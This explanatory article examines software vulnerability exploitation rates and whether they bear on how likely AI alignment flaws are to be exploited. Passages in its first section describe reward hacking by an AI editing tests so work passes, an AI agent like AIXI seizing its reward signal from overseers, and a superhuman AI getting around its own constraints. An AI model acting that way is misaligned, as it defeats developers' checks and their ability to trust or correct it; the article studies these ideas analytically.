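# Software vulnerability exploitation rates as evidence about unexploited AI flaws

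## What is the argument from unexploited software flaws?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do what its owner does not allow. Researchers and software makers publish tens of thousands of new ones every year, and only a few percent are ever seen in a real attack. Some people take this as a reason to doubt the most confident predictions of disaster from artificial intelligence. They argue that if most software flaws go unused, a flaw in an AI's goals, or in the limits on its behavior, need not make catastrophe almost certain. Others reply that the low rate comes from human attackers, and that an AI far more capable than people would try harder to get around its own limits than any human attacker tries to break into a stranger's software.

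The disputed figure is the exploitation rate, the share of a stated set of software flaws that attackers have used by a stated date. People who apply it to AI treat it as a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable group, used as a starting estimate for a new case.

### From a coding mistake to an attack

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to medical clinics. A patient logs in and opens an appointment at a web address ending in the appointment's number, say 4821. The programmer made the page look up that number and display the record, but forgot to make it check whose record it is. As a result, any patient who changes 4821 to 4822 in the address bar can read a stranger's medical details. Testing misses this vulnerability because the testers click only on their own appointments, so nobody knows about it.

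Two years later a researcher notices the flaw and writes a short script that counts upward from 1 and saves every page it gets back. The script is an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. (An exploit written only to show that a flaw is real is called a "proof of concept".) She tells the company privately, and the company releases a corrected version, or patch. The flaw gets a numbered record, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in the public register of known vulnerabilities. If a criminal had found the flaw first and used it before the patch came out, it would have been a zero-day.

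A patch protects only the clinics that install it. The others still run the old code, and anyone can now read in the CVE record roughly where the weakness is. A clinic might judge how urgent the update is by looking up the flaw's score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. Suppose a thief then runs the script against a clinic that never updated, and an investigator finds thousands of consecutive page requests in the server's logs. The flaw now counts as "exploited in the wild", meaning that someone has seen it used in a real attack rather than in a laboratory or demonstration. It may also go onto a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEV catalog. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one, and the company VulnCheck keeps a larger one.

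Few software flaws lead to a publicly known exploit. In a 2019 column for the computing association USENIX, the security analyst Dan Geer expressed the number that do as a product, S × F × V × E × P. S is the number of lines of new code, F is the fraction of those lines that are wrong, V is the fraction of those flaws that create vulnerabilities, E is the fraction of vulnerabilities that attackers turn into weapons, and P is the fraction of those exploits that comes to public attention. In a hypothetical example, a million lines with one mistake per thousand contain 1,000 flaws. If 5 percent of the flaws create vulnerabilities, attackers exploit 4 percent of those, and investigators notice half of the exploits, there are 50 vulnerabilities, 2 exploits, and 1 known exploit. Someone who knew about all 50 vulnerabilities would report an exploitation rate of 2 percent when the true rate was 4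 percent, because every published rate includes the factor P.

### Flaws in an AI

An alignment flaw is a difference between an AI's goals, or the limits on it, and what its developers intended. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on a 2025 book about AI risk, describes an example from the video game CoinRun. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to play the game by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. During training, going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favored the goal the researchers intended.

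Other alignment flaws lie in constraints, which are the rules, checks and technical barriers meant to limit what an AI does. Suppose a developer asks an AI to repair a program and scores the work by whether automatic tests pass. If the AI has permission to edit the tests, it can get full marks without repairing anything. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

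The word "exploit" means something slightly different for AI than for software. In the clinic example, the flaw was in the booking program and the thief was a separate person. With an AI, an outsider may use the flaw, for example by tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, but the AI may also act on the flaw without an attacker, as it did in CoinRun when the coin was moved.

### Why writers on AI borrow from computer security

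The comparison starts from the security mindset, the habit of judging a design by asking how an intelligent adversary could defeat it. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone you named. Good engineers think about how to make things work, Schneier wrote, while "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail." Schneier added that the point is to notice weaknesses, not necessarily to exploit them. The essay does not discuss how often people would go on to exploit the weaknesses they find.

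Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known pessimist about advanced AI, gave a mathematical reason for the habit in the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad, and at a billion inputs per second the expected wait for a bad one is around 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Random inputs will almost certainly never make the program misbehave, but an attacker who understands it can work out a bad input directly.

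Yudkowsky argues that rare bad cases matter when something is selecting for them, even if it isn't hostile. An attacker does this, and so would a powerful AI searching for the best way to reach a goal. His advice to AI developers follows from this. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast while its developers slept, he answered that the developers should not have to guess. They should build a system that suspends itself after a set amount of improvement, so that a wrong guess about speed does no harm.

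Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from the same period on an explanatory wiki, extends the comparison. An engineer building a bridge needs one design that stands up, whereas a cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack opponents can think of, and a long run of failed attacks does not prove that the next will fail. The page's main AI example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that chooses actions to maximize a reward signal. Hutter imagined people teaching the agent by controlling this signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal from them. In doing so, it would be working as designed. The page does concede that, unlike in ordinary security, there should be no adversary in the first place if everything goes right with an AI, though it calls this "a large 'if'".

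Both texts also adopt a rule about small flaws, quoted from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, which is to fix a flaw even when nobody can say how it would cause harm. The example is that companies used to send email with the made-up return address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered donotreply.com and began receiving the replies, including bank statements and information about military sites in Iraq. The rule is hard to fault as advice to designers, since it takes little effort to follow and protects against harms they failed to imagine. But it is a poor guide to how many harmless-looking flaws are actually harmless, because people don't tell stories about the ones that never mattered.

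Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the comparison to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. They use computer security, along with space probes and nuclear reactors, to show how hard alignment is. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) summarizes their point that the guardrails on such a system would have to hold in every odd case an intelligent adversary might find, and that the adversary might be the AI itself. Kraus also reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI.

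### The argument in three steps

The argument from unexploited flaws accepts the comparison with computer security and then looks at what attackers have done with the flaws available to them. No standard statement of it seems to exist. The version here is a reconstruction from pieces that appear in several online disputes:

1. Attackers never exploit most known software flaws.
2. Alignment flaws resemble software flaws in the relevant way: a flaw makes harm possible, but something more has to happen before the harm comes about.
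3. So the existence of an alignment flaw does not make its exploitation near-certain.

For an AI with at most one flaw, the chance of disaster by this route is the chance that the flaw exists, times the chance that something exploits it if it does, times the chance that exploitation ends in disaster. The product can reach 99.5 percent only if each of the three probabilities is at least that high. Pessimists have put most of their effort into showing that flaws will exist and that a hostile superhuman AI would win. Someone who fully accepts both points but puts the chance of exploitation at 5 percent, roughly the rate for software flaws, gets a 5 percent chance of disaster by this route.

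The conclusion allows that alignment flaws are common and that some of them would be fatal. It also allows a high probability of exploitation, as long as the evidence for it is more than the flaw's existence. The argument depends almost entirely on the resemblance in step 2. In the clinic example, the "something more" was a thief who heard of the flaw, thought it worth the trouble and found a clinic that had not updated. The two sides disagree about whether anything comparable is needed before an AI's flaws are exploited.

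The main objection is that the exploitation rate reflects human attackers, who have limited time and limited motive. A superhuman AI would have neither limit, so the rate may be very weak evidence about what it would do with a flaw in its own constraints.

### Where the pieces come from

An early example is a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, posted on the forum LessWrong. The commenter, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, asked whether lax security might be a sensible response to the threat. Identity thieves hold most people's credit card details, yet hardly anyone loses more than a few dollars, and firms treat fraud as a small yearly cost. If the security experts were right, the commenter wrote, the world financial system should be about to collapse. Another reader was less reassured, arguing that small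 holes can grow without warning. In the dialogue, the security expert allows that skimping on security is not a mistake for a product that is offline, handles no money, holds no valuable data and cannot injure anyone, but would not put a powerful AI in that category.

*An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (Schneier, 2019) discusses a similar case for software alone. A reader objected that foreign states might already have access to industrial systems and be saving it until they need it. This is Geer's P again, since the absence of visible attacks is weaker evidence than it looks if the most capable attackers are also the quietest.

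In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc drew on experience in computer security. "POC || GTFO" is a hackers' motto that means roughly "show a proof of concept or get out". lc wrote that it is easy to describe an attack that a competent engineer will believe in, but that such attacks usually fail on some small technical detail that a defender had already considered. lc's example is Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighboring parts of it. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so those who predict failures seem more reliable than they are. This supports a claim similar to step 1, but lc was writing about proposed attacks that do not work, whereas the exploitation rate also covers flaws that would work but that nobody bothers to use. lc's remedy was to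 ask for demonstrations, though one reader drew the stronger conclusion that arguments for AI doom deserve suspicion when no empirical story backs them.

*What can we learn from insecure domains?* (2024), also on LessWrong, comes closest to the full argument. It notes that cryptocurrency, ordinary networked computers and AI agents are all badly insecure, and that clever people stand to make money by attacking them, yet ordinary users mostly get by. It adds nuclear weapons to the list and asks why the world hasn't ended if it is so fragile. The post gives no exploitation rate, and it is about how whole systems fare rather than how often someone uses a given flaw. It also doesn't explain the pattern, which makes it hard to tell whether the pattern would extend to an AI, since whatever protects a bank customer (a refund, say) may have no counterpart there.

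People who know the software record well have also drawn the opposite conclusion from it. In *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post, someone who had worked in both attack and defense since 2000 guesses that only a few non-trivial programs could go a year without a payout if they carried a million-dollar bounty for bugs. The writer admits that companies survive their breaches, citing the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered from one of the largest data thefts in history, but attributes this to customers and other victims bearing much of the loss. With a misaligned superhuman AI, the writer expects annihilation by default, which would leave nobody to absorb the loss.

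Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly criticized the comparison itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, faulted the book for using parables and analogies where it needed evidence. Kraus warned that historical analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. One critic whom *IABIED Book Review* summarizes pointed out that engineers can often swap neighboring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, while a comparable change would wreck a rocket or a cryptographic protocol. If these critics are right, both the book and step 2 lose some support, because step 2 depends on AI flaws and software flaws being alike. None of the three reviews mentions how rarely attackers use the software flaws they already know about.

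## What share of known software vulnerabilities has been exploited?

Published estimates of the exploitation rate range from under half a percent to about 15 percent. Most of the variation comes from what researchers chose to count. Their samples ranged from a few popular products to every published CVE. Some counted any recorded attempt as exploitation, while others required a public report of an attack. They also tracked exploitation over different periods, from a few months to many years.

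### Where the evidence comes from

Most counts of exploited vulnerabilities start with data from sensors. Some sensors are devices that security companies such as Fortinet place in their customers' networks, and others are honeypots, computers that researchers put on the internet as bait. Traffic is compared with signatures, which are stored patterns typical of particular attacks. In the clinic example, a signature might match a fast run of requests for consecutive appointment numbers. When traffic matches the signature for a CVE, the sensor's owner logs exploitation activity against that CVE for that day.

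A sensor match shows only that someone tried to exploit a flaw. The target may have already installed the patch, or may never have had the vulnerable software. Estimates based on sensors therefore count flaws that attackers have tried to use, whether or not any attempt worked.

EPSS is trained on these logs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each CVE, including the flaw's age, the product's vendor, words in the flaw's description, and whether anyone has published exploit code. A machine-learning model identifies which combinations of facts tended to be followed by exploitation activity within 30 days, and gives every CVE a new probability of such activity each day. The designers leave out whether sensors have already seen attacks on the flaw, because when they included it, the model gave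 low scores to almost everything without a recorded attack and was little help in predicting the next target. As a result, a flaw that criminals are known to be using can still have a modest EPSS score.

KEV catalogs differ because people compile them from evidence of past attacks. According to Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, matters to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure, and has a fix or workaround. Government agencies then have to fix it, usually within two weeks. CISA admits in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that even requiring a CVE number can be a problem, since a new zero-day may not have one yet. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploits, doesn't restrict its catalog to government systems. It gathers public reports from many organizations and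 adds attacks on its own "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it leaves exposed.

### The main estimates

The highest estimate is 15 percent, for the narrowest set of flaws. Nayak and colleagues found that attackers had used that share of the known flaws in Windows, Microsoft Office, Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, according to *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017).

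Figures for software in general are lower. OODA Loop's *Only 5.5% of all vulnerabilities are ever exploited in the wild* (2019) reported a study in which attackers had used 4,183 of 76,000 flaws found between 2009 and 2018. This is probably the source of the "5 percent" that later papers quote. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the system, found that 921 of 25,159 CVEs, or 3.7 percent, were exploited within a year of publication. The 2023 EPSS paper found exploitation activity against 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs, or 6.4 percent. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) updated that count to 13,807 of 237,687, a little under 6 percent.

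Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned a study of the CVEs published in 2019. The resulting report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, found evidence that about 2.6 percent of them (473 of more than 18,000) had been exploited by the middle of 2020.

Counts based on KEV catalogs are lower still. CISA's catalog had 1,228 entries in December 2024, roughly 0.5 percent of the approximately 260,000 CVEs then registered. *threatbook* (7h3ram, 2026), a personal dashboard, showed about the same share at the end of April 2026. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its larger catalog in 2025 (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026, *Exploit Intelligence Report 2026*). It added another 495 in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of CVEs published in those six months (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

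| Source | Flaws counted | Evidence of exploitation | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues, cited by Bullough and colleagues | Known flaws in Windows, Office, Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader | Attacks on the general public's computers | Before 2017 | 15% |
| OODA Loop | 76,000 flaws | Real-world attacks | 2009–2018 | 5.5% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2019 | 25,159 CVEs published June 2016 to June 2018 | Mainly sensors | First 12 months after publication | 3.7% |
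| Kenna Security (vendor) | More than 18,000 CVEs published in 2019 | Sensors, threat reports and malware analysis | To June 2020 | 2.6% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022 | Sensors | July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% |
| Cyentia Institute (vendor-sponsored) | 237,687 CVEs published by May 2024 | Mainly sensors | To May 2024 | 5.8% |
| Mell and Spring | About 260,000 CVEs | CISA's KEV catalog | To December 2024 | 0.5% |
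| Condon and colleagues (vendor) | 48,174 CVEs published in 2025 | 884 flaws of any age added to VulnCheck's catalog | 2025 | 1.8% |
| Condon and colleagues (vendor) | 40,085 CVEs with 2025 numbers | 422 of these same CVEs in VulnCheck's catalog | 2025 | 1.1% |
| Garrity (vendor) | CVEs published January to June 2026 | 495 flaws of any age added to VulnCheck's catalog | January to June 2026 | 1.4% |

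Several of these estimates are close to 6 percent, but they are not independent. Jay Jacobs of the Cyentia Institute led both EPSS papers and helped produce the 2024 study, and Fortinet and AlienVault supplied sensor data for all three. Companies that sell help with choosing which vulnerabilities to fix also paid for much of this work, and a low exploitation rate is good for their business. VulnCheck instead benefits from having a longer list than CISA's. Most of the estimates come from people or companies with a stake in the subject, though that doesn't make the estimates wrong.

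The choice of products accounts for much of the gap between 15 percent and the rest. In the 2019 EPSS data, attackers had exploited 21 percent of the flaws in Microsoft products within a year, but under 1 percent of those in products from Apple or Google. A study of four widely used Microsoft and Adobe products was therefore bound to give a high figure. Leaving out software that hardly anyone runs also raises the figure. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, another study with Kenna, found only 37,014 of 108,314 published CVEs in the live networks of more than 500 organizations. About 5 percent of all published CVEs were both present in those networks and known to be exploited, which is roughly 15 percent of the CVEs that were present.

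Some much larger figures in the research literature count flaws as exploited without evidence of an attack. Bullough and colleagues describe one dataset in which 27 percent of flaws counted as exploited because they had an entry in Exploit Database, a public archive of exploit code. In another, the share was 73 percent, which included flaws for which an exploit was only rumored. A third dataset, which relied on attack signatures from the security company Symantec, gave 1.3 percent. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* reports that, of 94,597 CVEs, 23 percent had exploit code and 2 percent had been seen in an attack.

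### Yearly ratios and cohort rates

The table's two entries for 2025 use the same catalog, but one is nearly double the other. The higher figure is a yearly ratio, the number of flaws first seen exploited in 2025, whatever their age, divided by the number published that year. The lower figure is a cohort rate, the share of a single group of flaws that attackers have used so far.

Suppose a register gains 1,000 flaws a year, and attackers exploit 20 of each year's flaws in the year of publication and 20 more in each of the next two years, for a total of 60. From the third year on, attackers exploit 60 flaws for the first time each year, 40 of which were published in earlier years. The yearly ratio is then 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. The cohort rate for the newest flaws is only 2 percent at the end of their first year, but it reaches 6 percent two years later.

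Now suppose the register gains 2,000 flaws a year from year 4 on, and attackers keep exploiting the same share of each year's flaws at the same pace.

| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Newly exploited, published this year | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Newly exploited, published earlier | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Yearly ratio | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
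| Cohort rate at the end of the first year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The yearly ratio drops by a third in year 4, although no flaw has become safer. The number of published flaws doubled, but the number exploited rose only from 60 to 80, because half of the exploited flaws came from earlier years, when fewer were published. So when publication is growing quickly, a falling yearly ratio is weak evidence that attackers are using a smaller share of flaws. The cohort rate avoids this problem, but it is always low at first and takes years to settle.

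Real data have the same mixture of ages. Of the 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025, 320 had been public for more than a year, and 111 of those for more than four years, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Fewer than half had 2025 numbers. The 1.4 percent for early 2026 is also a yearly ratio, except that it covers half a year. It had been 2.7 percent in late 2023. In the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose by 45 percent over the previous six months and newly exploited flaws by 10 percent, so some of the latest fall is what the invented register would lead one to expect. (How far AI bug-finding explains the rest is a question for a later section.)

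A fair cohort rate tracks every flaw for the same length of time. The 2019 EPSS paper did this by including only CVEs with a full year of follow-up. The 1.1 percent rate for 2025 is based on unequal periods, because a flaw published that January had nearly twelve months to be exploited and one published in late December had a few days.

The Cyentia Institute's timing data show roughly how much a cohort's exploitation rate grows over time. Of the flaws known to be exploited, 40 percent were first attacked within a month of publication and 70 percent within a year, while 7 percent were first attacked after three years or more. If the 3.7 percent found after one year is 70 percent of the final total, that total is about 5.3 percent, close to the share that sensors have recorded for the register as a whole. This estimate is probably a little low, because recently published flaws have not yet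 had time to be attacked late.

### Errors and their direction

The most obvious error is that investigators miss attacks, the problem Geer's formula expressed as P. Signature-based sensors recognize only the attacks someone has written a signature for. The 2019 EPSS paper points out that individual flaws of several common web types rarely get their own signatures. One such type is directory traversal, in which an attacker retrieves files from outside a web server's public folder. A general signature can catch the whole class, but then the log does not show which CVE the attacker used.

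Coverage also depends on where the sensors are. A honeypot on the internet will not detect a malicious message sent to one person's phone, for example. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, uses honeypot data from the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation. It reports that the honeypots have detected attacks on only a quarter of the flaws in its combined KEV catalogs. They have detected attacks on 45 percent of those in network devices, 2 percent of those in operating systems, and none of those in Apple products.

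Comparing the sensors' detections with CISA's catalog gives a rough estimate of how many exploited flaws the sensors miss. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake, marking some and then seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The sensors in the Cyentia Institute's 2024 study had detected activity against 705 of CISA's 1,117 entries, or 63 percent. If they had detected 63 percent of all exploited flaws, the true number would be about 21,900 rather than 13,807, and the exploitation rate would be 9 percent instead of 6. The method assumes that the flaws in CISA's catalog are typical, but they are prominent flaws that signature writers are likely to cover, so the sensors may well have detected less than 63 percent of the others.

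Counting attempts as exploitation can overstate the share of flaws that attackers have used successfully. Mell and Spring note that many attackers may be scanning for a flaw after every relevant system has been patched, which would produce plenty of activity but no break-ins. Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 13,807 flaws attackers have used to break in.

The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, written with the network equipment maker Cisco, found that 94 percent of CVEs with evidence of exploitation were missing from CISA's catalog. The 2024 study's figures put the share at about 95 percent, since 705 is 5 percent of 13,807. In 2025 CISA added 245 flaws to its catalog, while VulnCheck added 884 to its own. CISA never meant its catalog to be complete, so 0.5 percent is best read as the share of CVEs urgent enough for the US government to order a fix,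 not as an estimate of the exploitation rate.

Even in the larger catalogs, counts depend on who is tracking exploitation. In *Zero Day Clock*, a critique of the site of that name, Jericho (2026) objects that almost nobody was tracking known exploited flaws in 2018, when the site's data began. The data therefore understate exploitation in older years, and some of the apparent growth since comes from better record-keeping. VulnCheck's count for 2025 benefited from a new source, the security company CrowdSec, and from the canaries whose results it began including that October.

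The measured exploitation rate is lower for recent flaws because evidence of exploitation can arrive late. In a December press release carried by TMCnet (2020), Kenna said that attackers had exploited 0.38 percent of newly discovered vulnerabilities, down from 1.64 percent in 2012. Kenna's other study, which waited longer and used six sources of evidence, found about seven times the 0.38 percent share for flaws from 2019. The two may also have defined exploitation differently, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to time. Still, a figure for flaws that are only months old is a poor guide to how many of them will eventually be exploited.

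The 2023 EPSS paper counted CVEs going back to the start of the register, but its records of attacks began in July 2016. A flaw that attackers used heavily in 2005 but had dropped by 2010 therefore counts as unexploited. The 6.4 percent figure undercounts exploitation of old flaws as well as new ones.

The exploitation rate depends partly on how many vulnerabilities are recorded. *CVE 100K by the Numbers* (2018), from the security vendor Rapid7, explains that for a long time a small number of people at the nonprofit MITRE handled the CVE list, so the count could rise only as fast as they could work. The program has since allowed many more organizations to issue CVE numbers. If the new entries are mostly obscure flaws that would once have gone unrecorded, the exploitation rate falls even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

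Flaws that never reach the register are harder to account for. Kenna reported that about 95 percent of the vulnerabilities its customers' scanners found had a CVE, though only 73 percent of those in network appliances did. This suggests that the register covers most of the flaws scanners can detect, but scanners may miss a very large number of others. Garrity counted 126 published CVEs from the 23,019 findings that Anthropic, an AI company, had reported from its bug-hunting project. Some of the findings may not be real vulnerabilities, but the register clearly holds only part of what people have found, and probably a small part of what exists.

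Adding unpublished flaws would probably lower the exploitation rate. Exploited flaws are likely to be overrepresented among published ones, because attacks are one way flaws come to be published. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used 29 percent of its 2025 additions on or before the day the CVE appeared, and some of those flaws might still be unknown if nobody had been caught using them. Exploited flaws could instead be underrepresented if spies hold many unpublished flaws that they use rarely and carefully, but that kind of exploitation leaves little evidence to count.

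### Zero Day Clock and the NIST metric

Zero Day Clock shows the number of CVEs published each year beside the number of flaws listed in KEV catalogs, under the caption "Two counts, never one ratio." By early September 2026, the counts for the year were 57,883 and 674, a ratio of 1.2 percent. According to the site, published records grew partly because more organizations are now allowed to file them, while catalog listings did not grow for that reason. A reader who calculated the ratio might therefore mistake the effect of new filing rules for a change in danger.

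The second half of that reasoning is doubtful. Garrity found that the number of exploited CVEs rose from 2024 onward as security companies began assigning CVE numbers on a large scale to flaws in WordPress plugins, the add-ons for a popular website-building system. Attackers may have been using such flaws all along, but flaws without CVE numbers were unlikely to be listed in a catalog of CVEs. Numbering more flaws therefore raised both the total number of CVEs and the number of exploited CVEs, though not necessarily in proportion.

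In one place, Zero Day Clock gives a rate for each severity level, the number of flaws attacked within 90 days of publication per 10,000 published. Its example figures are 270 for critical flaws and 92 for high-severity ones, or 2.7 and 0.9 percent. Using the same 90-day window for every flaw removes the problem of mixed ages, but the denominator still depends on who may issue CVE numbers.

Mell and Spring took the opposite approach at NIST and tried to calculate what the catalogs leave out. Their "likely exploited vulnerabilities" metric, or LEV, estimates the probability that sensors have already seen someone exploit a given flaw. It is meant to fill gaps in KEV catalogs and to make up for EPSS's blindness to past attacks. The calculation takes a flaw's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day period since it was first scored. If those scores are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

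LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that the flaw was not attacked in one period, and their product is the chance that it was not attacked in any of them. The formula scales down the final score if its period is not yet complete. One of the paper's examples is a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy. Its EPSS score never exceeded 16 percent over 20 periods, but its LEV was 70 percent.

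Adding up the LEV values of a set of flaws gives the number that attackers are expected to have exploited. For CVEs published since March 2023, when the third version of EPSS came out, the expected share exploited as of January 2025 was 1.5 percent. It rose to 4.7 percent when Mell and Spring included CVEs back to February 2022, to 8.7 percent with those back to April 2021, and to 14.6 percent for all CVEs. They attribute the rise to older flaws having had more time to attract attacks, but warn that earlier versions of EPSS were less accurate.

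Mell and Spring treat these results as lower bounds, because an attack on a flaw makes further attacks more likely and EPSS scores do not account for past attacks. But the formula needs the chance of a *first* attack in each period, which should be lower than the EPSS score. The score is an average over flaws that attackers already use and flaws they have never used, and the Cyentia Institute found that most of the flaws attacked in any month had been attacked before. Suppose that 100 similar flaws each have a score of 5 percent for 20 periods, and that attackers use the same five flaws every time. The scores are correct and only 5 percent of the flaws have been exploited, but the formula gives each flaw a 64 percent chance of having been exploited.

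The totals suggest that something like this has happened. LEV implies that sensors should have seen attacks on 39,925 CVEs by January 2025, but less than eight months earlier, the organizations that supply EPSS with its data had seen attacks on only 13,807. Subtracting one of NIST's totals from another also gives an expected rate of 29 percent for flaws published between April 2021 and February 2022, far above anything sensors have recorded for a comparable group. Mell and Spring list the assumption that periods are independent as a possible source of error, and they say that the metric's margin of error is unknown. The 14.6 percent figure is almost certainly too high, while the 1.5 percent figure for recent flaws rests on better scores and fewer multiplications.

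### How far exploitation spreads

In all of these rates, a flaw that one attacker tried once counts the same as a flaw that criminals use every day across the world. Jacobs calls "exploited in the wild" a "relatively meaningless label" in his part of the 2024 study, and the data support him. Among more than 100,000 organizations, half of the exploited CVEs appeared in no more than about 1 in 4,600. Only 9.1 percent of exploited CVEs reached more than 1 in 100 organizations, and 4.5 percent reached more than 1 in 10.

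Kenna found the same pattern among the 473 exploited flaws from 2019. For three-quarters of them, fewer than 1 in 11,000 organizations detected an exploitation attempt in the six months after publication. Attempts to exploit the most widespread flaw reached one organization in three. These figures also count attempts, so the share of organizations broken into through any given flaw must be smaller.

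Exploitation is also uneven over time. Of the nearly 14,000 CVEs that attackers had ever used, about 10,000 were used in 2023. By May 2024, a quarter had not been used for more than a year, and half had been used within the previous week.

The exploitation rate depends heavily on how widespread attempts must be for a vulnerability to count as exploited. In the 2024 study, 5.8 percent of CVEs had at least one recorded exploitation attempt. About 0.5 percent had attempts against more than 1 percent of organizations, and about 0.3 percent had attempts against more than 10 percent of organizations.

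### The range that the data support

The evidence suggests that about 1 to 4 percent of all flaws in the register are exploited in the first year after publication. The lower figure comes from VulnCheck's catalog, which covers only part of a year of attacks for many of the 2025 flaws, and the upper figure comes from sensor data in the 2019 EPSS paper. Over a longer period, the share with at least one recorded attempt rises to around 6 percent. Allowing for attacks that sensors miss could raise it to 9 percent or more, while counting only successful attacks would lower it by an unknown amount. The 5 percent used earlier to illustrate the argument about AI is a reasonable figure for published flaws in general, but the rate for flaws in a few very popular products is about three times as high.

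## Why do attackers leave most known flaws alone?

Attackers leave known flaws alone for three kinds of reasons. First, they have limited skill, time and money. Second, a flaw may be of little use where it is, for example because nobody can reach it from the internet or an intruder would gain nothing by using it. Third, attackers who can already break into enough computers don't need another way in. The first kind wouldn't hold back an attacker with more skill and patience than today's criminals, but the other two might still apply. How well the exploitation rate predicts what such an attacker would do therefore depends on how much each kind contributes.

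### Limits of the attacker

Turning a known flaw into a working attack can take a lot of work. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) points out that a researcher's proof of concept often only makes the program crash or hang. A thief needs code that takes control of the program and works reliably on other people's computers. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites a study of zero-days by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop. Some code takes much less time, such as the script in the clinic example, which would have taken minutes to write because it only had to count.

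Security advice often assumes an attacker who will sooner or later use every flaw available. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, replaced this attacker with one who avoids work. Their model covers mass attackers, meaning criminals who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, and leaves out spies who study a single target. A mass attacker pays a large fixed cost to build an exploit and very little to keep using it. The income depends on how many unpatched machines the exploit reaches, so a second exploit adds income only from machines that the first one misses. Leaving out patching and interest, the second exploit is worth building if

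r × ΔN > C

where r is the income per machine, ΔN is the number of extra machines it reaches, and C is the cost of building it.

Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to build, each machine brings in $1, and 200,000 machines run the vulnerable version of a program. The first exploit makes a profit of $150,000. An exploit for another flaw in the same version would reach no new machines (ΔN is zero), so it would lose $50,000. An exploit for a flaw in a different program, on 80,000 other machines, would make a profit of $30,000. A rational attacker builds that exploit and ignores the second flaw in the first program, however severe it is.

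In the full model, the attacker also decides when to build a new exploit. Patches gradually reduce the income from the old one, and the attacker waits longer to replace it when a new one would cost more or reach fewer extra machines. Allodi and colleagues predicted from this that mass attackers would use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and go a long time between new exploits.

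They tested the predictions on records from the antivirus company Symantec, which had logged attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million rows described a pair of successive attacks on similar computers. If attackers avoid work, both attacks should usually use the same flaw. Pairs that use different flaws in different versions of a program should be less common, and those that use different flaws in the same version should be the rarest.

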